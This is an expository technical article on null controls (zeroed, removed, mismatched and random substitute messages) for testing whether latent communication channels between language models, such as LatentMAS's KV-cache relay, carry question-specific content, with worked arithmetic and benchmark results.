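# Null controls for communication channels: mismatched, zeroed and random substitute messages

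## What a null control for a communication channel is meant to show

A null control for a communication channel is an experimental condition in which a researcher replaces the signal that one model passes to another with something that should not carry the information under test. The models, question, instructions, scoring and everything else stay the same. Researchers use such controls to find out why a system with a channel scores higher than one without. The second model may have used information from the first, but a channel also adds other things, such as extra input and instructions, that can change the score even if no information about the question gets across.

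The sender is the model that produces the message, and the receiver is the model that takes it in. Null controls matter most when the message is not ordinary text and nobody can read it. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen methods of latent communication, in which language models exchange internal vectors instead of words.

### How LatentMAS passes a message

The running example is one of these methods, LatentMAS, in which one language model passes its KV cache to the next. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*.

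A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer a token has a vector, its hidden state, and the layer updates that vector using the tokens that came before. To do so it computes three further vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. For the token at position t, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token up to t, turns those products into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

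$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{j\le t} w_{tj}\,v_j,\qquad w_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here d is the length of a key vector. A token's key determines how much weight the token gets, and its value is what it contributes. Tokens draw only on what came before them, so adding a token at the end doesn't change the earlier keys and values. The model therefore stores the keys and values for every token at every layer in the KV cache, rather than recomputing them for each new word.

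The cache began as an engineering shortcut. It holds everything from the earlier text that the model can draw on when it produces the next word, so another copy of the same model that is given the cache can continue as though it had read the text itself.

LatentMAS does this in a chain. Four copies of one model play a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, and they differ only in their instructions. (Zou and colleagues also tested a version with several specialists and a summariser.) The relay from planner to critic works like this:

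1. The planner reads the question along with an instruction to design a step-by-step plan.
2. It writes nothing. The system takes the planner's last hidden state, multiplies it by a fixed matrix that maps it back into the range of vectors the first layer expects, and feeds the result in as if it were the next token. It repeats this for m "latent steps"; Zou and colleagues tried values of m from 0 to 80.
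3. If the planner's input had t tokens, each layer's cache now has t + m positions. The system places the whole of it in front of the critic's own cache, layer by layer, so that the critic's queries can match the planner's keys.

The critic adds its own positions and passes them all to the refiner, the refiner does the same for the solver, and only the solver writes text. None of this requires training. The pipeline is still in use. *SkillMem* (2026) uses it as its base system, and *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) examines which of the sender's positions need to be in the message.

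On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 81.1% right alone, 92.3% in a four-agent chain that exchanged text, and 93.8% in LatentMAS. On medical exam questions, the same three figures were 53.0%, 75.0% and 75.3%. Zou and colleagues describe the transfer as lossless and prove that the receiver's output is the same whether it gets the cache or processes the sender's outputs afresh. The proof goes up through the layers one at a time. In both cases the same model computes the keys and values from the same inputs, so the keys and values are identical, and so are the attention results.

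The theorem establishes that the planner's cache reaches the solver without loss, but this would be equally true of a cache for a completely different question. Whether the solver uses the content has to be tested, and the set-up gives some reason to doubt that it does. The solver's prompt repeats the question in full and includes this advice about the latent information: "Ignore it if it is not helpful for solving the target question." Every planner cache also contains the same role instructions, so a solver that received the cache for the wrong question would still have an instruction to plan step by step in its context.

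Zou and colleagues ran an ablation (an experiment that removes or replaces one component) in which the agents kept the latent steps but passed on the last 128 tokens of decoded text. GSM8K accuracy fell from 93.8% to 85.5%. This compares two media, one of them truncated. Both deliver a message about the right question, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy depends on the message matching the question.

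### Three claims inside one gain

Suppose a channel raises accuracy by five points, and somebody concludes that the models are communicating. That conclusion bundles together three claims:

- The message encodes something about the sender's input. Anyone who held the message could guess better than chance what the sender had seen.
- The receiver's behaviour depends on the message. Change the message and the output changes.
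- The dependence is on content specific to this example. The receiver does better with the message computed from the question in front of it than with an equally well-formed message computed from some other question.

For LatentMAS, the claim about encoding is close to true by construction, since the system computes the cache from the question. Dependence is also easy to produce, because adding a few hundred positions in front of almost any prompt will shift the attention weights. Most people use "communication" to mean the claim about specific content, which the gain of five points doesn't establish. If the systems with and without the channel also have different prompts, as they do when LatentMAS is compared with a single model, the gain doesn't even establish dependence.

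### Signalling without listening

The distinction between encoding and dependence comes from older research on agents that start with no language and learn by trial and error to send each other symbols. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) called the two properties positive signalling and positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically dependent on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if at least one message makes it behave differently than it does when it receives a vector of zeros. They found that most measures then in use assessed signalling.

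An agent may signal even when the other agent doesn't listen. Lowe and colleagues showed this with a simple two-agent game. Each agent saw a pair of payoff tables and sent one symbol to the other, then both chose an action at the same time and collected a reward. The tables had 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols respectively, and the experimenters drew new payoffs at random every round. The agents' interests overlapped only in part, so it would help each of them to know what the other was about to do.

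After training, the agents seemed to announce their moves. Lowe and colleagues measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, which is 0 if the two are independent. In the two-action game it was 0.20. If the messages fully revealed the actions, it would be at most ln 2, about 0.69. Messages chosen at random scored 0.001.

The experimenters then trained new agents and, throughout training, replaced every message with a symbol drawn uniformly at random. Each agent still produced its own symbol, but the other agent never received it, so no information could pass between them through the messages. These agents' symbols indicated their moves as clearly as the earlier agents' had, and they earned just as much.

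| Training condition | Speaker consistency (2 / 4 / 8 actions) | Reward (2 / 4 / 8 actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered | 0.20 / 0.51 / 0.54 | 1.43 / 1.63 / 1.12 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.20 / 0.49 / 0.60 | 1.42 / 1.60 / 1.13 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 / 0.43 / 0.69 | 1.39 / 1.65 / 1.07 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.03 / 0.12 / 0.02 | 1.41 / 1.58 / 1.12 |

The lower two rows show where the correlation came from. Each agent used one network with shared layers and separate outputs for actions and messages. To choose actions well, the shared layers had to sort the inputs by best action, so any message output built on them would correlate with the action, even without training. Most of the correlation disappeared when messages had a separate network. The messages did contain a clue to the opponent's action, but the receivers ignored it because the payoff tables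 already gave them the same information. Lowe and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the opponent's action and found that they did about as well without the message.

This is a toy setting, and Lowe and colleagues don't claim that the failure is common. They conjecture that it could occur wherever actions and messages share layers.

To measure listening directly they proposed the causal influence of communication, or CIC (Natasha Jaques and colleagues developed a variant at about the same time). Take one round of the game and hold the receiver's observation fixed. Set the message to each possible symbol in turn, and record the receiver's action probabilities each time. Then compute the mutual information between message and action within that round, and average over T rounds:

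$$\text{CIC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a,m}p_t(a,m)\log\frac{p_t(a,m)}{p_t(a)\,p_t(m)}$$

where p_t(a, m) is the probability that the sender sends m in round t, times the probability that the receiver, given m, then does a. Working within a round is important. A receiver that always makes the best reply to an announced move will sometimes pick one action and sometimes the other, depending on the payoffs, and if one pools all the rounds the relation between message and action averages out to nothing.

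The results were about as low as they could be. In the two-action game 89.3% of rounds came within 2% of the minimum, and in the eight-action game 99.9% did. (The published minimum is not 0, as one would expect of a mutual information, but the logarithm of the number of symbols: 1.386 for four symbols, against an average of 1.408. The figures seem to carry a constant offset, and the distance from the floor is the part to read.)

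The evidence for LatentMAS has a problem similar to the signalling trap. Zou and colleagues had the intermediate agents write out text alongside their latent steps, and checked by hand whether that text was right. It was right in 77 of the 80 cases where the solver's final answer was right, and wrong in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong. They take this as evidence that the text is a faithful probe of the latent thoughts, which it may be. But the text and the answer are both more likely to be right on easy questions than on hard ones, so this pattern could appear even if the solver ignored the cache entirely.

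CIC measures whether the receiver reacts to messages. It can't establish the claim about specific content, because a receiver can react strongly without any benefit. It also requires trying every possible message, which is easy with ten symbols but impractical with a KV cache, so an experimenter has to choose a few substitutes and compare those.

### Total, generic and pairing effects

Let A(matched) be the receiver's accuracy when each question comes with the message computed from it, A(mismatched) its accuracy when each question comes with a real message computed from a different question, and A(none) its accuracy with no message. Three differences follow:

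- total effect = A(matched) − A(none)
- generic effect = A(mismatched) − A(none)
- pairing effect = A(matched) − A(mismatched)

Add the generic effect to the pairing effect and A(mismatched) cancels, which leaves the total:

total effect = generic effect + pairing effect

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) uses the name "pairing effect" in its audit of LatentMAS; *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2027) calls the same difference content-attributable gain. The identity is simple arithmetic and holds whatever the mechanism. It doesn't imply that the matched message has two separable ingredients, since a mismatched message might do harm by pointing the receiver at the wrong problem. A(none) doesn't appear in the pairing effect, so experimenters can disagree about what counts as "no message" and still agree about the size of the effect.

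In an invented example, a receiver answers 200 questions. It gets 140 right (70%) with no message and 140 right with matched messages. The total effect is zero, and a developer who ran only these two conditions would probably conclude that the channel is inert.

With mismatched messages, however, the receiver gets 120 right, or 60%, so the generic effect is −10 points and the pairing effect is +10. Putting a block of foreign vectors at the front of the context reduces the number of correct answers by 20, perhaps because it disturbs the format of the answers, and the content about the right question raises it by 20. The channel does carry something useful, and it might be worth looking for a less disruptive way to insert it.

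If the receiver had instead got 160 right with mismatched messages, the generic effect would be +10 and the pairing effect −10. A message about another question would help, while one about the actual question would leave the receiver no better off than silence, perhaps because it commits the receiver to the sender's mistakes. The two scores the developer looked at would be the same as before. Generic and pairing effects can nearly cancel in real experiments too. Zhang and Emu report a total effect of −1.00 points for LatentMAS on GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter model, made up of −6.17 generic and +5.17 pairing.

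### Compared with what?

Any statement that a message helped has a comparison built into it, and researchers have settled on four.

Researchers can compare the message with silence by removing it or setting every entry to zero. This roughly measures the message's total effect, though Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail on zeros only because they were absent from its training.

A mismatched control replaces an example's message with one from another example. The substitute is a real message with the usual form and statistics, but it belongs to a different question. Comparing results with the original and substitute messages therefore measures the effect of pairing each message with its own question.

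Researchers can compare real messages with noise matched to them, for instance random values with the same mean and variance. This noise keeps the chosen statistics but removes the rest of the structure, including any general information about the task that a mismatched message would still carry.

Alternatively, researchers can train a receiver on the substitute from the beginning, as Lowe and colleagues did when they scrambled the symbols. This receiver can adapt to the substitute during training, so a lower score is harder to attribute to unfamiliar input. However, this method requires a second training run and compares two different receivers.

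## Removing or zeroing the message

Comparing a system's performance with and without a message directly measures whether the channel helps, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to add one. Latent channels have drawbacks. LatentMAS, for example, requires the sender and receiver to use compatible models, and it leaves no transcript for a person to check. A developer will accept those drawbacks only if accuracy rises, and for that decision it hardly matters whether the rise comes from content about the question or from some general effect of having a cache in front of the prompt.

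The comparison can also show that a channel is harmful. Cheng and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. It got 88.3% right with the LatentMAS cache and 95.6% with no cache. A mismatched control would have missed this, because caches from other questions gave almost the same score as the matched ones, 88.1%. The effect also varies by task. Zhang and Emu, who found a 1-point loss for the same model on GSM8K, found a 15-point gain on 60 competition problems from MATH-500, with one run each.

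Removing or zeroing the message is also easy to set up. It doesn't require choosing a donor message and matching its length, as a mismatched control does, or describing real messages statistically, as a random control does.

An experimenter who removes the message must also choose the receiver's prompt. Cheng and colleagues' silent receiver kept the prompt written for a receiver with a cache, so only the relay changed. That is the right way to isolate the channel, but a developer would probably also want to see how the model does alone with a prompt written for working alone.

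### A block of zeros still takes up attention

Experimenters silence a channel by either removing the message or zeroing it. With removal, the receiver starts with an empty cache, as if there had never been a sender. Zeroing sets every number in the message to 0 but keeps its positions, so after a 500-position message is zeroed, the receiver still has 500 positions in front of its own text at every layer.

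It is tempting to treat a block of zeros as equivalent to nothing, but the attention formula gives a different answer. The dot product of any query with a key of zeros is 0, and exp(0) is 1. So the zeroed position gets a share of the attention weight. Its value is also zero, which means that it contributes nothing to the output, while the weights on the real tokens shrink to make room for it. Gong (2026), in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*, works this out for one zeroed position: if the exponentials of the existing scores sum to Z, the new sum is Z + 1, and every old weight shrinks by a factor of Z/(Z + 1). For n zeroed positions:

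$$\text{output}_{\text{zeroed}}=\frac{Z}{Z+n}\;\text{output}_{\text{removed}}$$

Suppose the receiver has three tokens of its own, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so their sum, Z, is 11.11.

| Zeroed positions | Weights on the three real tokens | Weight on the zeros | Size of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.49, 0.18, 0.07 | 0.26 | 74% |
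| 40 | 0.14, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.78 | 22% |

The output vector keeps its direction and gets shorter, so each token takes in less from the rest of the prompt than it would have done otherwise. (This is the effect in a single layer. Later layers then work from the altered vectors, and the changes can compound.)

How much shorter depends on the scores. If one token has a score of 8, its exponential is about 2,981, and 500 zeroed positions take only 14% of the weight. If the receiver has 100 tokens that all score −3, their exponentials sum to about 5, and the same 500 positions take 99%. Ordinary training does little to favor one of these situations over the other, because adding a constant to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. The level of the scores matters only when someone inserts a position whose score is fixed at 0. The same zeros should therefore affect different models, and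 even different layers of one model, very differently.

A zeroed position isn't harmful in itself, and some designers include one on purpose. The *ReLIC* paper (2024), on training embodied agents, notes that adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax (the formula that turns scores into weights) is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are zero, and that this lets the model attend to nothing. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) trained a small language model with this change, and the model still relied on the first few real tokens to absorb spare attention. But that model was trained with one zeroed position from the start, whereas a LatentMAS receiver is given hundreds of them for the first time during the test.

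Masking is a halfway option that leaves the message block in place but sets its attention weights to exactly 0. Zhang and Emu use it to check their code. Once they mask the message, swapping it for another should change the output by no more than numerical noise. If the output changes more than that, information is reaching the receiver by some other route.

Zeroing is even less predictable when messages are hidden states or embeddings. These vectors often pass through further layers before the receiver attends to them, and Gong points out that an added position encoding or bias term can make a zero vector nonzero. Where the system allows it, a careful experimenter would test both a zeroed message and no message. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) zeroes every element of the message in one condition and has a separate setting that turns communication off, which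 gives predictions identical to those of the unmodified model. Lowe and colleagues would have had to redesign their agents to test them with no message, because the networks had a fixed input for the other agent's symbol that could not be left empty.

### Three results from zeroing the same kind of cache

Cheng and colleagues zeroed the LatentMAS cache on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver has the question in its own prompt. They used 500 questions per benchmark and ran each condition five times. For some models, they also removed the cache.

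| Receiver and benchmark | No message | Zeroed | Mismatched | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.4% | 92.0% | 89.2% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.6% | 95.8% | 88.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | 96.2% | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.2% | 60.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, GSM8K | not run | 1.1% | 80.3% | 79.2% |

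If zeroing were a clean measure of what a channel contributes, one could simply subtract the zeroed score from the matched score and ignore the other two columns. One would then conclude that the channel is worth 15 points on MedQA, does harm on ARC-Challenge with the 4B model, and supplies nearly all of Nemo's ability to do grade-school maths. The difference between matched and zeroed scores is really a sum of three terms:

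A(matched) − A(zeroed) = [A(none) − A(zeroed)] + [A(mismatched) − A(none)] + [A(matched) − A(mismatched)]

The first bracketed term is the damage from the zeros, and the other two are the generic effect and the pairing effect. Each of the three results comes from a different term or combination of terms.

On MedQA, zeroing the cache lowered the 8B model's score by 14.7 points, while substituting a cache computed from a different exam question lowered it by only 0.4 points. Of the 14.7 points, 3.7 are damage from the zeros, 10.6 are the generic effect of having some real cache, and 0.4 is the pairing effect. A developer who had run only the zeroing control could reasonably have mistaken the whole drop for evidence that the sender's medical reasoning was getting through.

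Much of the generic effect may come from formatting. The scoring program marks an output wrong if it cannot find an answer in it. This happened with 554 of the 2,500 outputs from the silent receiver, 660 from the receiver given zeros, and only 34 from the receiver given matched caches. Compared with silence, matched caches produced 275 more correct answers and 520 fewer unreadable ones. If slightly more than half of those 520 would have been correct in a readable form, formatting would account for the entire gain. Among readable outputs, the silent receiver was right more often (82% against 76%), though the questions on which it gave no readable answer may well have been harder. Cheng and colleagues claim only that formatting explains part of the generic effect.

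With the 4B model on ARC-Challenge, zeroing the cache raised accuracy from 88.3% to 95.8%. Removing the cache entirely gave almost the same score, so the zeros did no detectable damage here. The generic effect was −7.6 points. Real caches lowered this receiver's accuracy whichever question they came from, and zeroing them removed that harm.

With a zeroed cache, Mistral-Nemo-12B fell from 79.2% to 1.1% on GSM8K. Lost information can't explain the drop, because the question was still in the prompt and a cache about another question worked as well as the right one. Either the zeros disrupted the receiver's computation, or the receiver needs some real cache in front of its prompt to work at all. Cheng and colleagues didn't run Nemo without a cache, so their data can't distinguish these explanations. Disruption seems much more likely, because a 12-billion-parameter model can presumably do some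 grade-school maths without a cache, and random caches produced a similar collapse.

Zeroing may have hurt Nemo's performance by removing something that all real caches share. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a handful of hidden-state values that are enormous and barely vary with the input, so they act like constants built into the model. Setting them to zero in two language models raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to infinity in one and into the thousands in the other. Setting them to their average values gave perplexities of 5.47 and 4.88. If Nemo depends on similar constants in the cache, zeroing would remove them, while a cache from any other question would supply them. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

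Damage from zeros doesn't change the pairing effect, but it makes zeroing a poor way to measure the generic effect. Cheng and colleagues call the matched-minus-zeroed difference a "total cache contrast" to avoid calling it a benefit.

### What to put in place of a removed activation

Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a model do, have long disagreed about the same problem. A standard experiment disables one component, such as an attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer), and measures how much worse the model gets. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes, a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so the experimenter has to put something in its place. A KV cache in front of a prompt is easier to deal with because the receiver can run without it. Where a channel doesn't allow that, the experimenter has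 the same options as interpretability researchers: zero, the component's average output, its output on some other input (called resampling), or a constant chosen by optimisation.

The argument for zeroing is that it removes everything. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zeroing removes both, while substituting the mean removes only the varying part. If a head mainly supplies a constant, mean ablation will make it look useless. In the paper's experiments, mean ablation also distinguished poorly between the heads identified as reasoning-related and a comparison set, since ablating either group reduced performance from about 60 to about 50.

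The usual reply is that zero is an arbitrary number. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes this precise for a unit that takes one value on a true input and another on its false partner. Put the midpoint between those values at 0 on a new scale, the unit's actual value at +1 and its partner's value at −1. Replacing the activation with v then lands at

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's value minus the actual one. If a unit has the value 4 on the true input and 6 on the false one, then m is 5 and Δ is 2, and setting the unit to zero lands at +5. The experimenter meant to delete the signal for "true" and has instead made it five times as strong. Zero is neutral only when the midpoint happens to be zero.

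*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) studied register tokens, extra positions that some image models have alongside those for the pieces of the image. Zeroing them lowered classification accuracy by up to 36.6 points. Replacing them with their mean, with noise, or with the registers from another image left performance within about 1 point of normal. The model needed plausible values in those positions, but not the ones computed from the image in question. This closely resembles the MedQA result.

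Zeroing doesn't always exaggerate a component's importance, however. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components thought to produce a prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling. It survived most often with zeroing because zeroing also removed the components that had worked against it. When only the identified components were replaced, the three methods agreed to within seven points.

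Some conclusions don't depend much on the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, in the language model GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's proposed ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with each of four replacements. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that its classification of components held under both zero and mean ablation, though the size of the effect changed.

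The argument for realistic replacements draws heavily on *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which compares two ways of corrupting a model's input but does not test zeros. One adds heavy random noise to the key words, and the other swaps those words for similar ones, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda then restored the original activations in one part of the model at a time to see which parts brought back the right answer. The effect in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was hard to see with swapped words. Across their settings, the noise peaks were two to five times as high. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, and they recommend swaps. Their evidence for this explanation is tentative, as they acknowledge, and swaps gave the sharper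 peaks on some arithmetic tasks.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object to all the standard choices. They say that a replacement value can hurt a model in two ways. It can delete information about the input, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing: the model treats the input as a different one, or ends up with a contradictory mixture unlike anything in its training. To keep spoofing to a minimum they replace the component with whichever constant does least harm:

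$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)$$

M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and the loss measures the difference between them. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant a. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses that its possible values would give as constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest of them. Since the best constant also carries no information about the input, any extra loss from another method must be spoofing.

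They measured this in GPT-2 small, on sentences that mention two people and stop just before naming the one who receives something, so that the model has to supply the name. For the median component, the loss from the best constant was 11.1% of the loss from zeroing, 33.0% of the loss from using the mean, and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. By their argument, spoofing accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the loss from zeroing. Resampling did more harm than the mean, even though it uses real activations. An activation from another input can point the model to a specific wrong answer, which an average is less likely to do.

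The best constant has to be found by training. *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. For a relayed cache, the equivalent would be a single learned block of keys and values placed before every question. This control would lack the simplicity that makes silence attractive. It would also be hard to beat, because the block could convey the answer format to the receiver. On MedQA, it might reproduce most of the gain from the relay.

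Real activations aren't automatically safe either, especially if an experimenter replaces only part of a vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes a model's normal states might form, swapping individual coordinates between states will eventually produce a state outside the shape. Suppose that normal states lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. The points (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) both qualify, but combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the origin. Substituting a whole message from another example avoids this problem within the message, but the receiver then has a cache about one question and a prompt about another.

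## Substituting another example's message

A mismatched message, unlike a block of zeros, has the form and statistics of a real one. Cheng and colleagues make this argument exact by considering a whole batch. Suppose there are 20 questions, each with its own cache. In the matched condition, the receiver gets every question with its own cache. In the mismatched condition, the experimenter reassigns the same 20 caches so that no question gets its own. The receiver therefore gets the same set of caches in both conditions, including any that are oddly scaled or unlike anything in its training. Only the pairing of caches with questions has changed, so malformed caches can't explain a drop in accuracy on their own.

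The guarantee covers the caches but not their pairing with prompts, so a mismatched cache may still mislead the receiver.

Zhang and Emu base every effect they report on messages that a model produced, and use synthetic messages, such as noise or scrambled versions of real messages, only as diagnostics. Cheng and colleagues give zeroed and random caches a larger role, because a pairing effect of zero is hard to interpret unless another substitute shows that the swap reaches the receiver at all. Both teams measure the pairing effect itself with real messages from other examples, so their disagreement is narrow.

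### Choosing the donors

A permutation that leaves nothing in its original place is called a derangement. The simplest one is a cyclic shift: question 1 gets the message from question 2, question 2 gets the message from question 3, and so on until question 20 gets the message from question 1. Cheng and colleagues applied a cyclic shift within each of 25 batches of 20 questions and kept the same assignment in every run. The whole procedure is short:

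1. Run the sender on every question in the batch and store the messages.
2. Assign each question a donor by shifting the list.
3. Give the receiver the donor's complete message, including the record of which positions are in use and the position number at which the receiver's own text should begin. Leave the receiver's prompt and question alone.
4. Score the output against the answer to the receiver's question.

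As a check, Zhang and Emu run the substitution code but give each question its own message. The pairing effect must then be exactly zero. If it isn't, the code is changing something besides the message.

Donors should also be about as long as the messages they replace. A longer cache gives the receiver more positions to attend to and pushes the receiver's own text to later positions. Cheng and colleagues keep the cache dimensions identical in all conditions, while Zhang and Emu look for donors of roughly the right length. Matching has a small drawback. If long questions tend to be hard, message length is a clue to difficulty, and a donor of the same length provides the same clue, so the pairing effect will not include that clue's contribution.

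An ordinary random shuffle is not a derangement. Each of n messages has a 1 in n chance of landing on its own question, so on average one message does, however large n is. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. In a batch of 20, one fixed point means that 5% of the supposedly mismatched messages are matched, and the comparison shrinks accordingly:

$$A(\text{matched})-A(\text{shuffled})=\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\big[A(\text{matched})-A(\text{mismatched})\big]$$

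On average, a true pairing effect of 10 points would show up as 7.5 points when messages are shuffled in batches of 4, 9.5 in batches of 20, and 9.98 if 500 questions are shuffled together. About 37% of random shuffles have no fixed point (an example that keeps its own message), 37% have one, and 26% have two or more, so a single shuffle of a small batch can shrink the measured effect much more than these averages suggest. The experimenter can redraw until a shuffle has no fixed points, which takes fewer than three attempts on average, or use a shift instead.

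A derangement gives no protection against near-duplicates. If a dataset contains the same problem twice with different names, one copy's message is practically a matched message for the other. Cheng and colleagues took questions in consecutive groups of 20 from the file, so every donor was close to its target in the file. That is harmless if neighbouring questions are unrelated. In a reading-comprehension dataset with several questions about each passage, this grouping would put much of the target's content back into the mismatched message, so donors should come from other passages.

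The number of donors per question also varies. Cheng and colleagues use one and rely on averaging over 500 pairs, while Zhang and Emu use four and average the results. If each run has independent random variation with variance v, the difference between one matched run and one mismatched run has variance 2v. Averaging four mismatched runs reduces this to v + v/4, or 1.25v. Four is a sensible number because even an unlimited supply of donors would only reduce the variance to v.

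However, Zhang and Emu assign the four donors independently, by length. A message of typical length could serve as a donor many times and an unusually long one never, so the two conditions no longer contain quite the same set of messages, and part of the exact argument no longer holds. Four different cyclic shifts would keep the sets identical, but the lengths would match less well.

### Zhang and Emu's decompositions

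Zhang and Emu tested LatentMAS with 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and 40 latent steps. They ran the receiver in four settings: with no message, with another example's message, with the current example's message, and with a message it had generated itself using the same amount of computation, which tests whether a separate sender is needed. For each question and random seed, they ran the receiver four times with other examples' messages and once in each of the other settings. They counted outputs with no readable answer as wrong.

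| Model and benchmark | Questions × seeds | Total effect | Generic effect | Pairing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| 8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

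The effects are in percentage points. In terms of answers, the 4B receiver got three fewer right out of 300 on GSM8K with matched messages than with none, and the equivalent of 18.5 fewer with mismatched messages. The 95% intervals for the generic and pairing effects both exclude zero, so both effects are probably real.

With the 8B model, both signs reverse. Messages from other questions appear to help, and messages from the right question appear to help less. But the total gain is two answers out of 120, so I would hesitate to draw conclusions from it.

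The MATH-500 results are larger but rest on a single run per question. The 4B model's total gain of 15 points is nine more problems solved out of 60. Its pairing effect of 6.67 points has a 95% interval from 0.42 to 12.50. With 60 problems and four donors each, one run changes the mismatched score by 1/240, or 0.42 points, so the interval excludes zero by the smallest possible step. For the 8B model, the pairing effect is three runs out of 160, and its interval includes zero. Most of that model's ten-point gain also appeared when the messages were about the wrong problem.

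Cheng and colleagues' larger samples provide a check on the GSM8K figures. Their scores for the 4B model break down as −1.60 = −3.12 + 1.52. The signs match Zhang and Emu's, but both components are much smaller. For the 8B model the breakdown is +0.64 = +0.64 + 0.00. Those questions came from the GSM8K training set. On 500 questions from the official test set, Cheng and colleagues found a pairing effect of −0.64 points, and its sign varied between runs. The two teams used different questions, so their results needn't agree exactly, but a negative pairing effect of more than two points at 8B now looks unlikely.

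Zhang and Emu also use mismatched messages to measure how far the receiver's predictions move, whether or not they improve. They take the receiver's probabilities for its first output token with the matched message, P, and with a mismatched one, Q, and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,R)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,R),\qquad R=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero if P and Q are identical. It equals the mutual information between the output and a fair coin that decides which of the two messages the receiver gets. This makes it a two-message version of Lowe and colleagues' causal influence of communication, and Zhang and Emu keep that name for it.

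The divergences ranged over several orders of magnitude and predicted accuracy poorly. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose even in runs where the first token's probabilities barely changed, while large changes on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge didn't reliably come with higher accuracy. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the receiver can write up to 2,048 tokens.

### What donors from the same benchmark have in common

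Planner caches for GSM8K share a subject as well as the role instructions, because they all come from grade-school word problems. Even the wrong cache therefore gives the receiver evidence that its problem needs a few steps of arithmetic and a numerical answer. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the donor example may also have the same answer letter as the receiver's question. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the answers matched for 26.4% of ARC-Challenge questions and 22.4% of MedQA questions, compared with 1.4% of GSM8K questions.

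Whatever the donor and the target have in common counts towards the generic effect. Let X be the example, T the task it belongs to, and M the message. Since the example determines the task, the information in the message splits into two parts:

$$I(M;X)=I(M;T)+I(M;X\mid T)$$

Shuffling messages within one benchmark breaks the link between message and example but keeps the link between message and task. It can therefore test only whether the receiver uses I(M; X | T), the information that distinguishes one example from others in the same task.

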